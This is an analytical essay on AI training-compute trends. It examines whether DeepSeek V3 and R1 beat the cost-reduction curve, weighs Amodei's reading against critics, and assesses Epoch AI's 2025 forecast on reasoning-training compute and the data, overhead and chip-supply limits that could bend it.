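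At 3x a year, V3 is almost exactly on trend. At every higher rate, it used more compute than a model of GPT-4's ability should have needed, so it matches those trends only if it was better than GPT-4. To match the 6x trend, V3 would have needed a capability score of about 1.82, just above the 1.81 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. To match the 16x trend, it would have needed about 2.11, slightly above the score of GPT-4.5, which came out two months after V3. Amodei thought V3 was somewhat weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If he was right, V3 was a little behind the 6x trend and far behind the 16x trend.

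The result for R1 differs from V3's, although R1 used nearly the same training compute: its reinforcement learning added less than 1% to V3's FLOP. If R1 was as good as o1, which scores 2.28 at its highest effort, reaching that score with GPT-4's methods would have taken 57 times GPT-4's compute. The implied fall in the compute needed for that score is about 24x a year over 22 months, faster than every estimate in the table except the top of Scher's range. This figure is very rough because it extends the fitted line far beyond GPT-4's scale. It also leaves out what R1's users pay for its longer answers, which matters because reasoning training departed from the trend in training compute partly by shifting compute to inference.

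The choice of benchmark can change the answer just as much. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that efficiency gains look small when the performance threshold is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more compute. With a hard threshold, early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to better methods. R1 therefore looks like a bigger advance over GPT-4 on competition mathematics than on a test that GPT-4 already did well on.

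### Two readings of DeepSeek

Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". If training costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so it would have been normal for it to cost about eight times less. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, he concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best, even if its reported $5.6 million was accurate.

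The result depends on the age gap between the models. Amodei's expected saving of three to four times assumes a gap of nearly a year, but elsewhere in the essay he compares V3 with US models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall 4x a year, that gap implies a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times, or 4.5 to 6.3 times after allowing for V3's lower quality. V3 would then beat the trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $25 million to $35 million. Amodei didn't give the exact cost, so outsiders can't tell whether V3 beat the trend, but it was close to it either way.

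He explained R1 differently. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to end soon, as everyone spent more. He also argued that when a new method lowers the cost of a given result, companies spend the savings on a better model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could apply DeepSeek's discoveries with far more chips.

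Investors initially drew the opposite conclusion, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever ...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the popular account that a small company had matched billion-dollar models for millions, so powerful AI might be far cheaper to develop than people had believed. The essay gives R1's advantage over o1 as about 27-fold, but that is the ratio of the prices charged to customers. Erdil attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's large profit margins.

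A better version of this argument doesn't depend on DeepSeek having beaten the trend. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer replying to Amodei agrees that R1 was no miracle and calls it the inevitable next step. The engineer argues that DeepSeek reached the leading edge with fewer resources by applying known techniques with excellent engineering, and that this shows restricting chips can't decide the race. If a given level of ability becomes several times cheaper every year, a company with a modest budget can always reach last year's frontier.

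Readers of Amodei's essay on LessWrong also objected that it never mentions R1-Zero. The ARC Prize team, who run a well-known reasoning benchmark, considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. Its success without worked solutions suggests that a developer can use less human data. It has less bearing on whether a developer can do without a large compute budget, since R1-Zero started from V3.

Both sides had interests at stake. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, and much of his case relies on costs that only Anthropic can check. Later evidence supports part of each argument. Companies kept raising their compute budgets after 2025, as he predicted, although this shows only that they thought the spending worthwhile, not that it was necessary. His prediction that cheap entry would soon end looks weaker, since Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the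 gap in ability between Chinese and US models had not changed much.

According to the same analysis, efficiency is unlikely to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Small companies can copy published methods, but so can large ones, and using a copied method still requires a new training run of perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that matching an existing model can be cheap, but it does little to show that a small budget is enough to produce the next one.

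### The forecast of May 2025

The early stage that Amodei described could last only while reasoning training was small. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up within about a year with the largest training runs, which used just over 10^26 FLOP. Growth would then slow to the pace of those runs, about fourfold a year.

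The forecast date depends on how much compute reasoning training started with. Epoch AI illustrated the forecast with a starting point near R1, which it believed had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP. From there, reasoning training had to grow about 170-fold to reach 10^26 FLOP, or somewhat more because the target was rising, which would have taken 8 to 15 months. From about 10^22 FLOP, which is closer to R1-Zero's real total, it would take 14 to 27 months, putting the crossover between July 2026 and August 2027. This correction matters only if R1 was a good guide to the largest runs. OpenAI may have used far more compute for o3, in which case the original date could still be right.

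The Decoder's report on the forecast gave 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP as typical for reasoning training. That range came largely from Epoch AI's figures for R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and both figures now look too high.

As of October 2026, the evidence for the forecast is suggestive but incomplete. xAI's chart for Grok 4, published two months after the forecast, showed reinforcement learning about level with pre-training, though not necessarily in FLOP, the unit the forecast used. Cursor reported in 2026 that post-training had overtaken the pre-training of its base model, but it isn't known to have trained at anywhere near 10^26 FLOP. A developer that starts from a small base model can reach parity without catching up with the largest training runs in the world, which is what the forecast was about.

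The forecast assumed that total training compute would keep growing fourfold a year, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, the comparison is harder to make. When a company shrinks its pre-training, reasoning can become its largest training expense even if spending on it has grown more slowly than predicted.

The forecast of a crossover within about a year may therefore have come true at xAI, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it did at other leading developers. Outsiders can't check the second part of the forecast, that growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, because none of these companies has published its reinforcement learning compute for a series of models.

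### What could bend the projection

Epoch AI warned that developers might run out of suitable problems. Reusing problems would delay this. In tests by Tan and colleagues, using each problem 25 times looked safe. If that holds for other models, a developer could repeat R1-Zero's questions about six times as often as DeepSeek did, which would cover a little over a year of fourfold annual growth. Longer answers would also use more compute without requiring new problems. After that, the developer would have to buy or generate problems. Epoch AI's 2026 review put data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

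Research overhead could slow the growth in compute for final runs even if total spending keeps rising. Suppose a company's research compute grows fourfold in a year while the share for final runs falls from 10% to 5%. Compute for final runs then only doubles. Denain and Wu had only one estimate for each company, so their data can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

New algorithms are the hardest influence to predict, and they have already changed one trend. Ho and colleagues extrapolated frontier capability scores from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Their method dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to around April 2024, months before o1, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. The method also detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contain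 none. Epoch AI's forecast allowed that reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had driven most of the early gains.

Chip supply limits the fourfold annual growth. Transformer reported that companies had lacked the compute to scale up pre-training while also running experiments and serving customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which they can do only while other companies hold most of it. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute grew fourfold a year while the total doubled, it would hold 80% after three years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion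 a year, and speeding up chip production enough to sustain the current pace would require dramatic economic changes.
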